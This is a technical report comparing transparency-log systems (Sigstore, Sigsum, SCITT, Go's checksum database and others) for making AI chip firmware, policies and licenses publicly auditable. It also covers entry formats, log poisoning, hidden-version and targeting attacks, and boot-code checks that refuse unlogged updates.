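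Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding certificates to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down three months later. Its current documentation describes them in the past tense. Chrome's *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) was more cautious. It asked operators of older logs to keep offering them for at least the first half of 2027, because only one operator had applied to run a tile-based log and the design was still unproven. Our vendor has no older log to maintain, so it should start with a tile-based one.

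A transparency system for AI chip firmware, policies and licenses cannot simply use existing certificate logs, because these keep out spam by accepting only certificates that lead back to an authority on their lists.

### The Go checksum database: one log for every download

Go programs are built from modules written by thousands of people, most of whom don't sign their code. When a developer first downloads a module, the Go tool saves its hash in a file called `go.sum`, and later downloads must match that hash. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that `go.sum` by itself can't show whether the first download was genuine. If an attacker tampered with that copy, the tool would check later downloads against the tampered version's hash.

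Go's checksum database, which Google has run since 2019, closes most of this gap. When someone first requests a module version's hash, the database fetches the module, computes the hash and appends it to a log. The Go tool compares every later download with the logged hash, checks an inclusion proof and rejects a mismatch. An attacker who wants to give one company an altered module would have to give everyone the same copy. The tool also checks each new checkpoint against the last one it stored, but Google could still serve one developer a different log from the start.

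A chip vendor could borrow the rule that each name and version has only one hash. Customers might find it more useful that the log works without the author's cooperation. If a vendor refuses to run a log, a group of cloud companies could log every firmware file they receive from it. Their chips would not require files to be in the log, so a secret update would still install. But an operator that checked each file against the log before installing it would discover that nobody else in the group had received it.

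### Sigstore: keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software without keeping a long-term key. It works like this:

1. The signer's computer creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated build system can log in under its own identity.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for ten minutes.
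3. The computer signs the file and discards the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate.

The verifier checks that the certificate names the expected identity and that a trusted timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. An attacker has no long-term signing key to steal, but one who takes over the identity can get a valid certificate at any time. The identity's owner therefore has to watch Rekor for signatures they did not make.

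Nvidia already uses a transparency log for some of its software, though not for chip firmware. Nvidia's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how AICR, one of its open-source tools, signs releases through Sigstore, whose log is called Rekor. Nvidia wanted to find any entry made under its release identity that did not come from a release. The original Rekor could not search for this kind of identity, so Nvidia would have had to read the whole log, which grew about 50 times faster than Nvidia could scan it. Rekor v2 delivers entries in tiles, which made scanning about a hundred times faster, so one process can now keep up.

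The new version also changed what signers receive. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log takes a few seconds to process each upload and returns an inclusion proof, which the signer should keep with the file. It no longer supplies a timestamp, so signers get one from a separate service. Sigstore also removed the search index, and now plans to periodically open a new log at a new address and freeze the old one. In the announcement, Sigstore promised to build in witnesses soon, and Nvidia's documentation lists them as a feature of the new version.

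Sigstore had planned to make Rekor v2 the default, but its *Rekor evolution* says the public service will keep the original version as its default for the foreseeable future, partly because the move to post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist quantum computers, will disrupt users anyway. Signers can still choose v2, as Nvidia has. Nvidia cautions that an out-of-date configuration file can send signatures to the original log with only a warning message. A team that watched only the v2 log could then miss some of its own releases.

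Sigstore suits a chip's drivers, management tools and build records, which ordinary servers check. It is less suitable for checks by the chip's start-up code, which would have to process a certificate, a timestamp from another service and rules about identities. A chip needs much less code to check a signature against one fixed public key. The vendor could use Sigstore to record which build system produced a firmware file, then sign the finished file with a key that stays in a hardware security module.

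### Sigsum: planning for a stolen log key

Sigsum is designed to withstand the attacker described earlier, who holds both the signer's key and the log's key. The project claims that this attacker can do nothing worse than deny service as long as they control fewer witnesses than a chip requires.

The rest of the design is small enough for simple devices. The signer submits a hash instead of the file, and the log hashes the submission again before storing it. This makes it hard to put offensive or illegal content into a log that nobody can edit. Each entry holds little more than the resulting checksum, a signature and a hash of the signer's public key. Monitors have to learn whose key it is from another source. The Sigsum project prefers this because people might otherwise trust a key just because they found it in the log.

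With Sigsum, the signer waits for an inclusion proof and enough cosignatures, because the log doesn't issue promises to include an entry later. In the first version of the design, this took up to ten minutes. The delay is a deliberate tradeoff that rules out issuing certificates instantly, but a firmware team that releases four times a year would hardly notice it. The operator can eventually shut the log down without affecting files already in circulation.

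To discourage spam, the log requires each signer to control a domain name, and it can limit how much each domain submits. Four firmware entries a year would fit within such a limit, but a million licenses on the first of every month would be a problem, and the vendor would probably have to run its own log for them.

Sigsum supports only one signature method, Ed25519, and one hash function, SHA-256. This keeps the code short and prevents an attacker from tricking a device into using a weaker method, but Sigsum has to change its format before it can use post-quantum signatures.

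### SCITT: a common format for statements and receipts

A chip log might have to hold statements from several parties, such as a regulator that signs licenses, the maker of the network card and an inspection laboratory that reports on each release. Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) defines one format for all these statements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in March 2026.

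*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how SCITT works. The issuer puts a statement, or just its hash, into a signed envelope that names the issuer and the subject, such as a particular firmware product. The log, called a transparency service in SCITT, verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. If the statement passes, the log adds it and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and a device can check both offline. The sample receipt in the standard is for the last entry in a tree of eight and contains three hashes, the same number as the proof for the firmware tree at the start.

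In a chip log, the registration policy might accept licenses only from the regulator's key, or changes to the list of approvers only with three signatures. SCITT requires the service to log the policy and to give auditors enough information to repeat every check. If the operator secretly loosened the rules for one entry, an auditor could show that the entry did not meet the policy in force at the time.

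An issuer can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts. A chip might require one receipt from the vendor's country and another from the customer's.

SCITT is less specific about what stops an operator from showing two histories. The standard forbids it but lets each service choose its protection, which could be trusted hardware, a consensus protocol or cryptographic evidence, so two services that follow the standard could offer very different security. A buyer who asks whether a log supports SCITT should also ask who cosigns its receipts.

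Two things the standard allows would be dangerous in a chip. First, a verifier may check a single receipt and rely on the service to have checked the issuer's signature. On a chip, that would make the log operator a second firmware signer. Second, a service whose key has been compromised may roll its log back to a point before the compromise. That could remove the entries investigators need most, though it may be a sensible way to recover a business system. A chip log should keep those entries, mark them as disputed and continue under a new key.

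### Microsoft's log in confidential hardware

Microsoft has announced a preview of Signing Transparency, a cloud service that follows the SCITT draft. It checks each submitted signature against a policy, adds the entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. Microsoft says the same principles apply to firmware.

The log runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a processor designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing the code and data inside. The enclave creates the key that signs receipts, and Microsoft says the key can never leave. If this works, a Microsoft administrator cannot copy the key to sign a false history. Only the log program can use the key, and a program that follows the log's rules would not sign two conflicting trees.

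An outsider still has to trust several things.

- **The processor.** In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, university researchers with physical access to a server extracted its attestation keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Microsoft has physical access to its own servers.
- **The program in the enclave.** The processor can report a hash of the program, but somebody has to compare it with published source code, and check again whenever Microsoft updates it.
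- **The stored history.** An operator who restored an old copy of the log's storage might get the honest program to continue from there and produce a second history. The software has to prevent this, and outsiders have to confirm that it does.
- **Microsoft's rules about who can submit and read entries.** The announcement describes the ledger as publicly accessible, but outsiders would have to confirm that they can read every entry.

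Relying on an enclave is also circular for AI chips, because the enclave's reports depend on processor firmware that a chip company signs, and the log is supposed to expose secret updates to such firmware. The problem is less serious if different companies make the enclave and the chips the log covers, because an attacker would then need both companies' keys.

The hardware makes cheating harder for an employee or an intruder without physical access. It protects much less against a secret court order, which could require Microsoft to help defeat the enclave. Microsoft does not mention outside witnesses in its announcement. With their cosignatures, customers would not have to trust the enclave to prevent a split view.

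### What happened to the blockchain alternative

Blockchains can also prevent split views, since their participants all try to agree on one history. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) built *Contour*, a log for software, on top of Bitcoin. They argued that gossip, in which users compare checkpoints afterwards, is a poor defence for software because a malicious update can switch it off. They wanted devices to confirm before installing an update that everyone could see the same log entry.

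Contour collects the hashes of many files in a Merkle tree and writes only the root into a Bitcoin transaction. The device receives a path of hashes from the file to that root and another from the transaction to a Bitcoin block. The proof takes about 1.3 KB for a batch of a million files. The device must also know which blocks belong to the real Bitcoin chain, so it downloads the short header of every block.

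The fees were low. In December 2017 a transaction cost about $4.21, up from $0.28 for the same transaction at the start of the year. Our vendor would need 16 transactions a year, four for firmware and one for each month's licenses, which would cost about $67 at the higher price. If the device waits for the usual six blocks, the delay is about an hour.

The headers are a bigger problem. Bitcoin adds about 144 blocks a day at 80 bytes per header, so each chip would need around 345 KB of headers a month to check a license whose own proof takes about 1 KB. The chip would also have to receive them over a network its owner controls. An attacker who cuts a device off from the real chain can create false blocks slowly and cheaply. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that this would cost $8.3 million if the attacker had a week, compared with about $2 billion to overpower Bitcoin as a whole. They suggested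 that devices raise an alarm if no block arrives for three hours, which would increase the cost to $91.8 million.

These are 2017 figures, and Bitcoin has far more computing power now, so an attack would presumably cost more. But the alarm would go off in any chip that had been switched off overnight or had no internet connection. A vendor would have to disable it for those chips, which most need offline checks. The billion-dollar smuggling project that Petrie had in mind could afford even $91.8 million, though the attacker would also need the vendor's signing key.

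Bitcoin preserves only the root, so Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn proposed archives that keep every version of the files. For Debian, a large Linux distribution, this meant storing 1.7 TB at the start and about 4 TB more each year.

Witnesses have largely taken over the job that Bitcoin did in Contour. They also act before installation, but the chip needs only their public keys and a few signatures, not block headers. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn objected that somebody has to assemble a group of witnesses who are not secretly the same party. That is still true, but for chips it seems easier than keeping a million devices up to date with Bitcoin.

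### Signatures for chips that will still be running in the 2030s

A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that most of these systems use today. No such machine exists yet, but Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* reports that Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt are aiming to finish moving to quantum-resistant signatures by 2029. A chip sold in 2027 could easily still be in use after that, and the vendor may be unable to replace a verification method built into the chip's permanent boot code.

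Quantum computers threaten the signatures on updates and checkpoints, including cosignatures. An attacker who could forge them all could show a chip a complete false history. The tree should remain secure, because quantum computers do not threaten SHA-256 in the same way.

The leading replacement, ML-DSA, has much larger signatures and public keys. In its smallest version, a signature takes 2,420 bytes instead of 64, and a public key takes 1,312 bytes instead of 32. A license with 24 hashes and five signatures (one from the vendor, one from the log and three from witnesses) would need about 12.9 KB of proof data instead of 1.1 KB. Data centres can easily deliver that much, but boot code with very little memory may not be able to handle it. The chip can permanently store only a 32-byte hash of each public key and receive the full keys with the update.

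Some log software already supports the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA. Tessera, an open-source library from Google's TrustFabric team for building tile-based logs, can sign checkpoints with it, and the team's test witnesses return ML-DSA cosignatures. *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Musings on Digital Identity, 2026) reports that the IETF has published a standard for using ML-DSA in COSE, the envelope format that SCITT uses.

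Sigstore needs more work to support newer signature methods. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that Sigstore's designers deliberately built most of it around one older method. Trail of Bits has since changed Rekor and Fulcio so that operators can choose which methods to allow. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a new design that reduces the verification data to a signed checkpoint.

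Website certificates may change even more. Google (2026) says Chrome has no immediate plan to accept post-quantum certificates in the traditional format and is helping to develop Merkle Tree Certificates. The current draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026), builds the log into the certificate. The certificate authority adds each certificate to its own tree and signs the root, so one signature covers a batch. A browser that already has the right checkpoint needs only hashes to check a certificate.

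Our vendor could issue licenses this way by putting a million licenses into a tree each month, signing the root once and sending each chip its license with 20 hashes and the cosigned checkpoint. The vendor would sign once instead of a million times, although each chip would still need four signatures instead of five. More importantly, the vendor could not issue a license without adding it to a tree, because a license would be valid only as part of one. Witnesses would still have to make sure that the tree was the public one.

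### The vendor's options

The table compares the systems for the invented vendor, including a log that it builds itself with Tessera.

| System | Who may write | Proof | Offline check | Post-quantum signatures | Burden on the vendor | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Anyone, but only certificates from approved authorities | Signed promise | Yes | Merkle Tree Certificates in draft | Not usable for firmware | Long established, moving to tiles |
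| Go checksum database | Its operator | Inclusion proof | After the first lookup | No | A model to copy, not a service to join | Long established |
| Sigstore with Rekor v2 | Anyone with an accepted identity or a key | Inclusion proof and separate timestamp | Yes, with complex software | Designed | Low, but log addresses change | In production, not the default |
| Sigsum | Anyone with a domain name | Cosigned inclusion proof | Yes, with simple software | Not in the published design | Low for firmware, own log for licenses | Running, with fewer users than Sigstore |
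| SCITT | Whoever the registration policy admits | Receipt | Yes | Supported by the format | Depends on the service | Standard since March 2026 |
| Microsoft Signing Transparency | Signers its policy admits | Receipt from an enclave | Yes | Not announced | Low | Preview |
| Own log built with Tessera | Keys the vendor lists | Cosigned inclusion proof | Yes | Available | High, including recruiting witnesses | Library in production, post-quantum witnesses in testing |
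| Contour | Holder of one Bitcoin address | Path to a Bitcoin block | Only with recent block headers | No | Low fees, demanding for chips | 2017 prototype |

A vendor that wants to log only firmware and to start soon should probably choose Sigsum. Of the ready-made systems, it has the most demanding threat model and requires the least from the chip. The main reservation is that quantum computers could break its signatures, so the chip would need a secure way to change its verification method later.

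Our vendor also has to log 12 million licenses a year, and its chips may still be running in the 2030s. It would do better to build its own log with Tessera, use ML-DSA from the start and have organizations in several countries cosign the checkpoints as witnesses. This option takes the most work, and the vendor would still depend on its witnesses for credibility.

SCITT's format is worth the extra code if a regulator or other manufacturers will also sign objects for the chip and the receipts carry cosignatures. Sigstore is the better choice for software that runs on ordinary servers, especially when many people and build systems need to sign. A customer that already relies on Microsoft's cloud could also ask for a Signing Transparency receipt, but a chip should not accept that receipt as its only proof. Before fixing any keys in silicon, the vendor should find out when its preferred witnesses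 will offer ML-DSA in production.

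## Designing the entries for firmware, policies and licenses

A vendor that runs its own log can put any bytes into an entry, and the proofs will work even if nobody can tell what the entry is about. Valsorda calls the choice of format the most important part of deploying a log. He wants an entry to hold enough information for monitors to find everything that concerns them, but not so much that it threatens privacy or lets someone fill the log with unwanted content. A chip monitor also has to judge whether an entry is legitimate, which it can do only if the entry contains a claim that could be false.

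Google states such claims explicitly. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* claims that a logged hash belongs to a specific version of an official Android module, and anyone with the module file can check this. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* claims that if a Google-signed app came out after 1 May 2026 and has no entry, Google did not intend to release it. A chip vendor could go further and claim that each product and version has exactly one image, which goes to every chip of that product. An unexplained second hash for the same product and version would disprove this claim.

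### Sigsum's 128 bytes and Google's Pixel log

A Sigsum entry consists of a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature. A monitor with the vendor's public key can find every entry signed under that key, but it can't distinguish firmware from a debug permission, or one product from another, until it gets the signed object from somewhere else.

The signature takes up half the entry, and it is included even though the log has already checked it. Möller and rgdd (2022), in *We include the checksum in tree_leaf. But what is it used for?*, want monitors to be able to verify every signature in the log without any further information. Otherwise a monitor could not distinguish a real use of the key from an entry that the log operator made up.

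Google's Pixel log, which covers factory images for the Pixel 6 and later phones, is at the other extreme. According to Google, each entry contains a build fingerprint (a readable string that identifies one Android build) and a digest of the metadata that the phone uses to check its software at start-up. Entries contain no signature or key, because Google writes every entry. Anyone can read the log to see which releases exist.

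Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how an owner can check a phone. The owner connects the phone to a computer, reads both values with two commands, joins them in the log's format and runs a program that looks for the result in the log. A compromised phone could presumably return the values of a genuine image. Google has a fuller procedure for people who want more confidence.

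| Log | What an entry contains | What a monitor learns without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Sigsum | Checksum, key hash, signature | A known key signed something |
| Pixel | Build fingerprint, digest of boot metadata | Google lists this build |
| Android modules | File hash, type of hash, package name, version number | Google lists this version of this module |

Readers need the "type of hash" field in the last row to know what a hash covers. According to Google's *Verifier of Binary Transparency for Pixel Factory Images* (2025), the log for Google's system apps has the same four fields, but the hash there covers a signed token instead of the app file. If a chip vendor hashed the code but left out the configuration tables, it could vary the tables from chip to chip without changing the entry.

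### A firmware entry

Our vendor could combine Sigsum's verifiable signature with readable fields like Google's.

| Field | Example | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | Firmware | Which rules apply to the entry |
| Image hash | SHA-256 of the complete image | Whether a copy of the file is the logged one |
| Product | 0007 | Which chips would accept the image |
| Version | 14 | Whether this version already has a different hash |
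| Minimum permitted version | 12 | Whether old, vulnerable releases still install |
| Signer key | Hash of the vendor's public key | Which key approved the image |
| Source revision | Hash that identifies the source code | Which code to inspect |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Whether that key really signed the entry |

The chip has to check the same fields that monitors search by. Suppose an attacker logs a malicious image under a discontinued product that nobody watches, then sends it to the vendor's newest chips. If those chips compare only the image hash, they will install it, and a monitor that follows the newest product will miss it. So the chip must reject an image unless the entry's product number matches the chip's own and the entry's version matches the one inside the image. The demonstration in Google's *Firmware Transparency* uses a similar record, a manifest that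 lists the device and its expected firmware hash. The device will not start if its firmware has a different hash.

Inconsistent spelling causes a milder version of the problem. Valsorda's keyserver removes stray spaces from email addresses and converts them to lowercase before logging them, because users are unlikely to monitor every variation. A chip vendor should use a fixed list of product numbers so no one has to search for "A-7", "a7" and "A7 rev. B".

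The minimum permitted version in a firmware entry prevents rollback, which an inclusion proof does not. For example, a chip that installs version 14 with a minimum of 12 records that minimum and from then on refuses any version older than 12. A monitor should raise an alarm if the minimum falls. It should also examine any sudden rise, because a higher minimum leaves owners fewer earlier releases to return to if the new one turns out to be bad.

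Google concedes that the metadata in the Pixel log cannot prove how Google built and released an image. A source revision in the log entry can't prove this either, but it commits the vendor to one version of the code. If investigators later ask what code went into firmware version 14, the vendor can't show them a more innocent version instead.

An earlier Android design, Google's *Android Firmware Transparency Log 1.0*, has the manufacturer sign its log submissions with a different key from the one that signs the image, so someone who steals only the image key can't add an entry to the log. Our vendor could do the same, though it would then have a second key to protect. If the vendor encrypts images separately for each chip, it should log the hash of the decrypted image, because otherwise every chip would have its own hash and comparing them would be pointless.

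### Log poisoning

Nobody can delete an entry from a log, so if the log accepts arbitrary content, someone can use it to publish malware or illegal images permanently. The operator may then have to choose between hosting them and shutting down. Even a short field can carry a message. Valsorda gives the example of a public key that spells out a slogan, and he logs a hash of each key instead.

A hash field can still be used to store arbitrary data, because a submitter can send any 32 bytes and call them a hash. A 1 MB file would fit in 31,250 entries. Sigsum's *Remove arbitrary bytes* (2021) introduced a second round of hashing for this reason. An attacker can still try different inputs until the output starts with the right bytes. Controlling four bytes takes about 4 billion attempts on average, and at four bytes per entry, the 1 MB file would need 250,000 entries. A determined attacker could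 do that much computing, but Sigsum also limits how much each domain can submit. The proposal described the change as moving the threat "from unlikely to very unlikely".

Hashes also keep the log small. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) replayed two years of updates to the Linux distribution Debian into a log that stored the source packages as well. By the end, the tree's database took up 443 MB and the packages 396 GB.

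Storing the packages also created a legal problem, because Debian sometimes has to withdraw a package over its copyright license. Hof and Carle solved this with a signed removal notice, giving the time and the reason, which the log returns to anyone who asks for the missing source. If the log stores only hashes, a vendor can remove a file from its own archive without changing the log entry.

The drawback is that somebody has to keep the files. Valsorda's keyserver stores each original key before it logs the hash, because outsiders can't tell a lost key from a malicious one that the operator is withholding. Our vendor should give a copy of each image to at least one outside archive before submitting the entry, so that a disk failure doesn't destroy the only copy.

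### A policy entry

A policy is usually short enough to log in full.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule, or a hash of its text | At most 1,024 chips in one network |
| Chips covered | All of product 0007 |
| Start | 15 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 15 June 2027 |
| Policy it replaces | Number 31 |
| Signer keys and signatures | Regulator and vendor |

If the log holds the full text of each rule, monitors can read new rules at once and nobody can withhold them. To limit poisoning, the vendor can write rules as fixed settings and numbers instead of free text. If part of a rule has to stay secret, the entry can hold a hash of that part, but then monitors depend on someone to show them the text.

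Setting a policy's start date later than its logging date gives people time to object before it takes effect. Two weeks' notice would be reasonable for a new network limit but too long for an urgent security fix, so the vendor would need a separate type of entry for emergencies. The expiry date stops anyone from reviving an old, more lenient policy years later. But it also makes it possible to change a chip's behavior by letting a policy lapse, so the default that applies afterwards should be in the logged firmware, where monitors can find it.

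The "chips covered" field is the easiest to abuse. A vendor may have legitimate reasons to treat some chips differently. An export rule may apply only in certain countries, or a safety limit only to one faulty production run. The entry should name a published class of chips instead of listing serial numbers, and state how many chips the class contains. Otherwise the vendor could define a class called "region 9" that contains only one customer's chips.

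### Fleet-wide and per-chip objects

If every chip of a product is meant to get the same image, special firmware for 500 chips has to appear in the log as a second hash for one version or as an extra version. Hof and Carle describe a "hidden version attack" that makes an extra version look ordinary. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1 and offers it only to the victim, then immediately releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone else. Both entries look proper, and other users go straight to 1.3.0 with no reason to look for the version they skipped. The package's author would notice the extra entry, but the author may be the attacker.

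They propose a minimum time between releases, or a fixed schedule, with an alert for any release that departs from it. That suits a vendor with four releases a year. An emergency patch would trigger the alert, and the vendor would have to explain the patch publicly, which seems acceptable.

Alarms like this work only if legitimate releases follow the rules. Hof and Carle checked whether each changed Debian package also had a higher version number. Only 1,717 of 3,010 releases had no exceptions, and some had thousands. The releases came from a version of Debian still under development, and nothing suggested an attack, but people would soon stop reading a monitor's alerts if thousands of them were false. A chip vendor can avoid this problem by having the log reject a second hash for the same product and version from the day the log opens.

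Such a rule wouldn't work for licenses, because each one has to name a particular chip. A million different hashes a month is therefore normal, and a license for a smuggled chip looks like any other. The best protection is to limit each license to an allowance of computing, as Petrie's sample does. Settings belong in fleet-wide objects. A vendor might want to add a "settings" field to licenses for customer support, but every license could then also serve as a policy update for one chip.

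### A million licenses in one entry

A monthly tree of 1,000,000 licenses can share a log with the firmware if the vendor logs only the tree's root, in an entry like this:

```
type:      license batch
month:     2027-03
count:     1,000,000
terms:     standard monthly allowance
root:      (32 bytes)
signer:    (hash of the license key)
signature: (covers all the fields above)
```

Each chip then receives its license with two proofs, one leading from the license to the batch root and the other from the batch entry to the log's root:

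```
license  --20 hashes-->  batch root, inside a log entry
entry    --4 hashes--->  log root, inside a cosigned checkpoint
```

A tree with 20 levels has room for 1,048,576 licenses, so the first proof contains up to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The length of the second proof depends on the size of the log, which gains 16 entries a year, four for firmware and 12 for licenses.

| | One entry per license | One entry per monthly batch |
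|---|---:|---:|
| License entries per year | 12,000,000 | 12 |
| Hashes per license, end of year 1 | about 24 | up to 24 |
| Hashes per license, end of year 10 | about 27 | up to 28 |

Batching hardly changes what the chip receives, because the proof still has to identify one license among millions. It does reduce signing work and the size of the log. With ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant method, batching would cut the number of signatures per year from 12,000,000 to 12, and the space they add to the log from about 29 GB to 29 KB.

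Logging one root for each month's batch of licenses also makes the use of a stolen license key easier to notice. A thief who wants to license 10,000 smuggled chips in March would have to publish a separate batch, so the log would show two entries for that month instead of one. An insider who helps assemble the regular batch could avoid this by adding the 10,000 licenses to it, because the log would still show only one entry.

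The count limits this a little. If the chip checks that its license's position in the batch is below the stated count, a batch of 1,000,000 can't yield more than 1,000,000 valid licenses. But the insider could leave out other chips, or raise the count in a month when the vendor has sold new chips.

Hof and Carle describe the closest published parallel. To catch a log that shows different histories to different people, they submit its root to a second log as an ordinary entry, and clients check a proof in each log. A monitor of the second log finds these roots and recomputes each one from the first log's entries, so it needs access to those entries.

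The same applies to licenses. A monitor that sees only the batch root can't tell whether the batch includes smuggled chips, whether one customer received ten times the usual allowance, or whether another received nothing. A chip's owner can check the license that arrived, but learns nothing about anyone else's. If the vendor published only the leaf hashes, at 32 MB a month, monitors could recompute the root and count the leaves, but they would need the licenses themselves to examine the terms.

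The vendor could make refusals easier to prove by giving each chip a permanent position in the tree and having chips accept only a license from their own position. If chip 731,204 did not get a license in March, the vendor could be asked for the leaf at that position and its inclusion proof. An empty leaf would be evidence that the vendor had withheld the license, while a leaf containing a valid license would suggest that the license was lost in delivery.

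New chips and replacements can't wait for the next monthly batch. But if the vendor created extra batches whenever it needed them, a thief could hide a batch among them. Daily batches would avoid this, provided the vendor logged one every day, even if it was empty. Any second batch on the same day would then stand out.

### How one image can still single out a chip

A common image rules out different code for different chips, but the code can still treat chips differently. Three lines would be enough:

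```
if serial number is on this list:        ignore the usage limit
if hash of serial number is on this list: ignore the usage limit
if a message is signed with key K:        do what the message says
```

A plain list exposes the targets to anyone who finds it. After ShadowHammer, Kaspersky built a tool that let people check whether they were on the attackers' list. Hashing the list doesn't hide much, because anyone who knows the serial number format can hash all million numbers in a few seconds and look for matches.

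Signed messages are harder to spot. The firmware might contain a remote-support feature that looks useful and does nothing for two years, until someone sends a signed command to 500 chips. If the log covers only firmware, it will have no record of that command. The ShadowHammer attack combined the two methods. According to CNCF's *ShadowHammer*, a summary by an open-source software foundation, the common installer led to a second stage on the listed machines.

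To prevent signed messages from bypassing the log, the vendor has to log **every signed input that changes what a chip does**, including settings, feature switches, debug permissions and support commands as well as firmware. It is safest to have one piece of code on the chip check all signed objects and require an inclusion proof for each, so that an engineer who adds a new type of message can't forget to log it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* has a stricter rule that the servers handling AI requests from Apple's devices must not have any mechanism for widening staff access while they run, such as a way to load additional software.

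A **ban on rules that depend on a chip's identity** would guard against hidden lists of serial numbers. Apple has a similar requirement, called non-targetability, that an attacker should not be able to go after the data of specific users. On an AI chip, only the code that checks licenses and the code that produces attestations need the serial number, and the hardware could keep it from all other code. Inspectors would then have to search only those two small components for hidden lists, instead of the whole image. Determined programmers could still recognize a chip by its location, the network card next to it or a particular pattern in the data it processes, so the ban would make targeting harder but not impossible.

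Someone also has to look for such tricks, so vendors need to **publish the code for inspection**. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers list the logged releases, download the matching binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. A chip vendor could offer an emulator so that researchers could run the firmware with different serial numbers and see whether anything changed, although this would not reveal code that is triggered by a secret message.

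Google's firmware demonstration includes a simple automatic inspector that downloads each logged image and searches it for the word "H4x0r3d". Anyone can run it, so it works even if the vendor takes part in the attack, but real malicious firmware is unlikely to contain such an obvious marker. Comparing each release with the previous one is more promising, because the reviewer has to read only the changes. This requires access to the source code, and someone has to rebuild the image from it to confirm that the two match. With only the binary, a reviewer might find a list of 600 serial numbers fairly quickly, but could easily mistake a dormant command for an ordinary support feature.

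## Making chips refuse updates that were not logged

A log protects chips only if something checks each update for a valid log proof and refuses those without one. The vendor can put that check in the chip's boot code, in the tool on the host server that installs updates, or in the vendor's own hardware security module (HSM), which holds the signing key and signs without releasing it. Alternatively, a customer or regulator can request an attestation from the chip and reject the chip if its firmware isn't in the log.

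| Where the check runs | What it refuses to do | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's boot code | Install or start unlogged firmware | Someone who can replace the boot code or tamper with the chip physically |
| Host's update tool | Send an unlogged file to the chip | Whoever controls the host, or has another way to write to the chip's storage |
| Vendor's signing HSM | Sign an unlogged file | Anyone with another copy of the key, or with another key that the chip trusts |
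| Remote party | Send data or a license to the chip | An owner who doesn't need that party, or anyone who can forge an attestation |

An operator that distrusts the vendor can rely on a check in its own update tool, because the operator has no reason to bypass it. A regulator that distrusts the operator can't rely on that check, because the operator could bypass it. If the signing key has leaked and the operator is helping the thief, only the check in the boot code still stops an unlogged update, so our vendor should build that check into its next generation of chips. For the million chips already in the field, the vendor may have to rely on the other three checks.

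### The check, step by step

Suppose version 14 of the firmware reaches a chip of product 0007 with its proof bundle. The chip does the following:

1. It copies the image into memory that the host can't write to, hashes it and compares the result with the image hash in the log entry. Without the copy, the host could swap the image after the chip had hashed it.
2. It checks the vendor's signature on the entry.
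3. It checks the log's signature on the checkpoint with a log key it already holds. A key that arrives in the bundle would prove nothing.
4. It checks the cosignatures against its own list of witnesses, counting each witness once, and confirms that they meet its quorum.
5. It works out the root from the entry and the inclusion proof, and compares it with the root in the checkpoint.
6. It confirms that the entry names product 0007, that the version in the entry matches the one inside the image, and that this version is not below the minimum it has stored.

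If every step succeeds, the chip installs the image and updates its stored minimum. Policy updates and licenses go through the same steps but have their own rules for the last step.

A chip has to reject any update that comes without a log proof. Barisani's *Armored Witness* shows the update code of Armory Drive, an encrypted USB drive whose firmware checks log proofs. As shown, the code verifies the proof if the update contains one, but otherwise skips the check and writes the update to storage. That leaves only the ordinary signature check at start-up.

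The chip should run the check at every start as well as at installation, because someone might write to its storage directly. The code that runs the check also needs protection. On many chips, permanent code called the boot ROM checks the signature on a small bootloader, which then loads everything else. If the log check is in the bootloader, anyone who steals the bootloader's signing key can sign a version without the check. Putting the check in the ROM prevents this, but the vendor can never fix a bug there. The check takes a manageable amount of code. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) lists 1,374 lines of C in a library that verifies Sigsum proofs offline, excluding the cryptographic functions but including code to read text files, which a chip wouldn't need.

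### Google's demonstration

Google's toaster demonstration includes a script in which an attacker repeatedly tries to install malicious firmware on the device, getting one step further each time.

| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Writes the malicious firmware straight into the device's storage | The device won't start, because the firmware's hash doesn't match the manifest |
| Changes the hash in the manifest | The vendor's signature on the manifest is no longer valid |
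| Signs the new manifest with the vendor's stolen key | The inclusion proof leads to the wrong root |
| Publishes the manifest and firmware in the log | The proof is now valid, but a monitor reports the new entry |

A device that checks only signatures would have accepted the third attempt. Google calls this the equivalent of the status quo.

The first attempt also shows why a check in the update tool isn't enough. The demonstration's tool verifies the log proof before installing anything, but the attacker never uses the tool. The tool also has a `--force` option, which the owner needs for the first installation or after a change of log, when the device has no earlier state from the current log to compare with. Anyone who controls the host could use this option too. In a data centre, a server's management controller can often install firmware as well, so an operator that relies on the update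 tool's check would need the same check in the controller.

The emulated device runs its check in the bootloader, which Google considers good enough for a demonstration. In a real product, Google would expect the check to be in mask ROM (code the manufacturer fixes in the silicon) or somewhere similarly secure. The demonstration also makes witnesses optional, so an attacker who had stolen the log's key as well could skip the fourth step.

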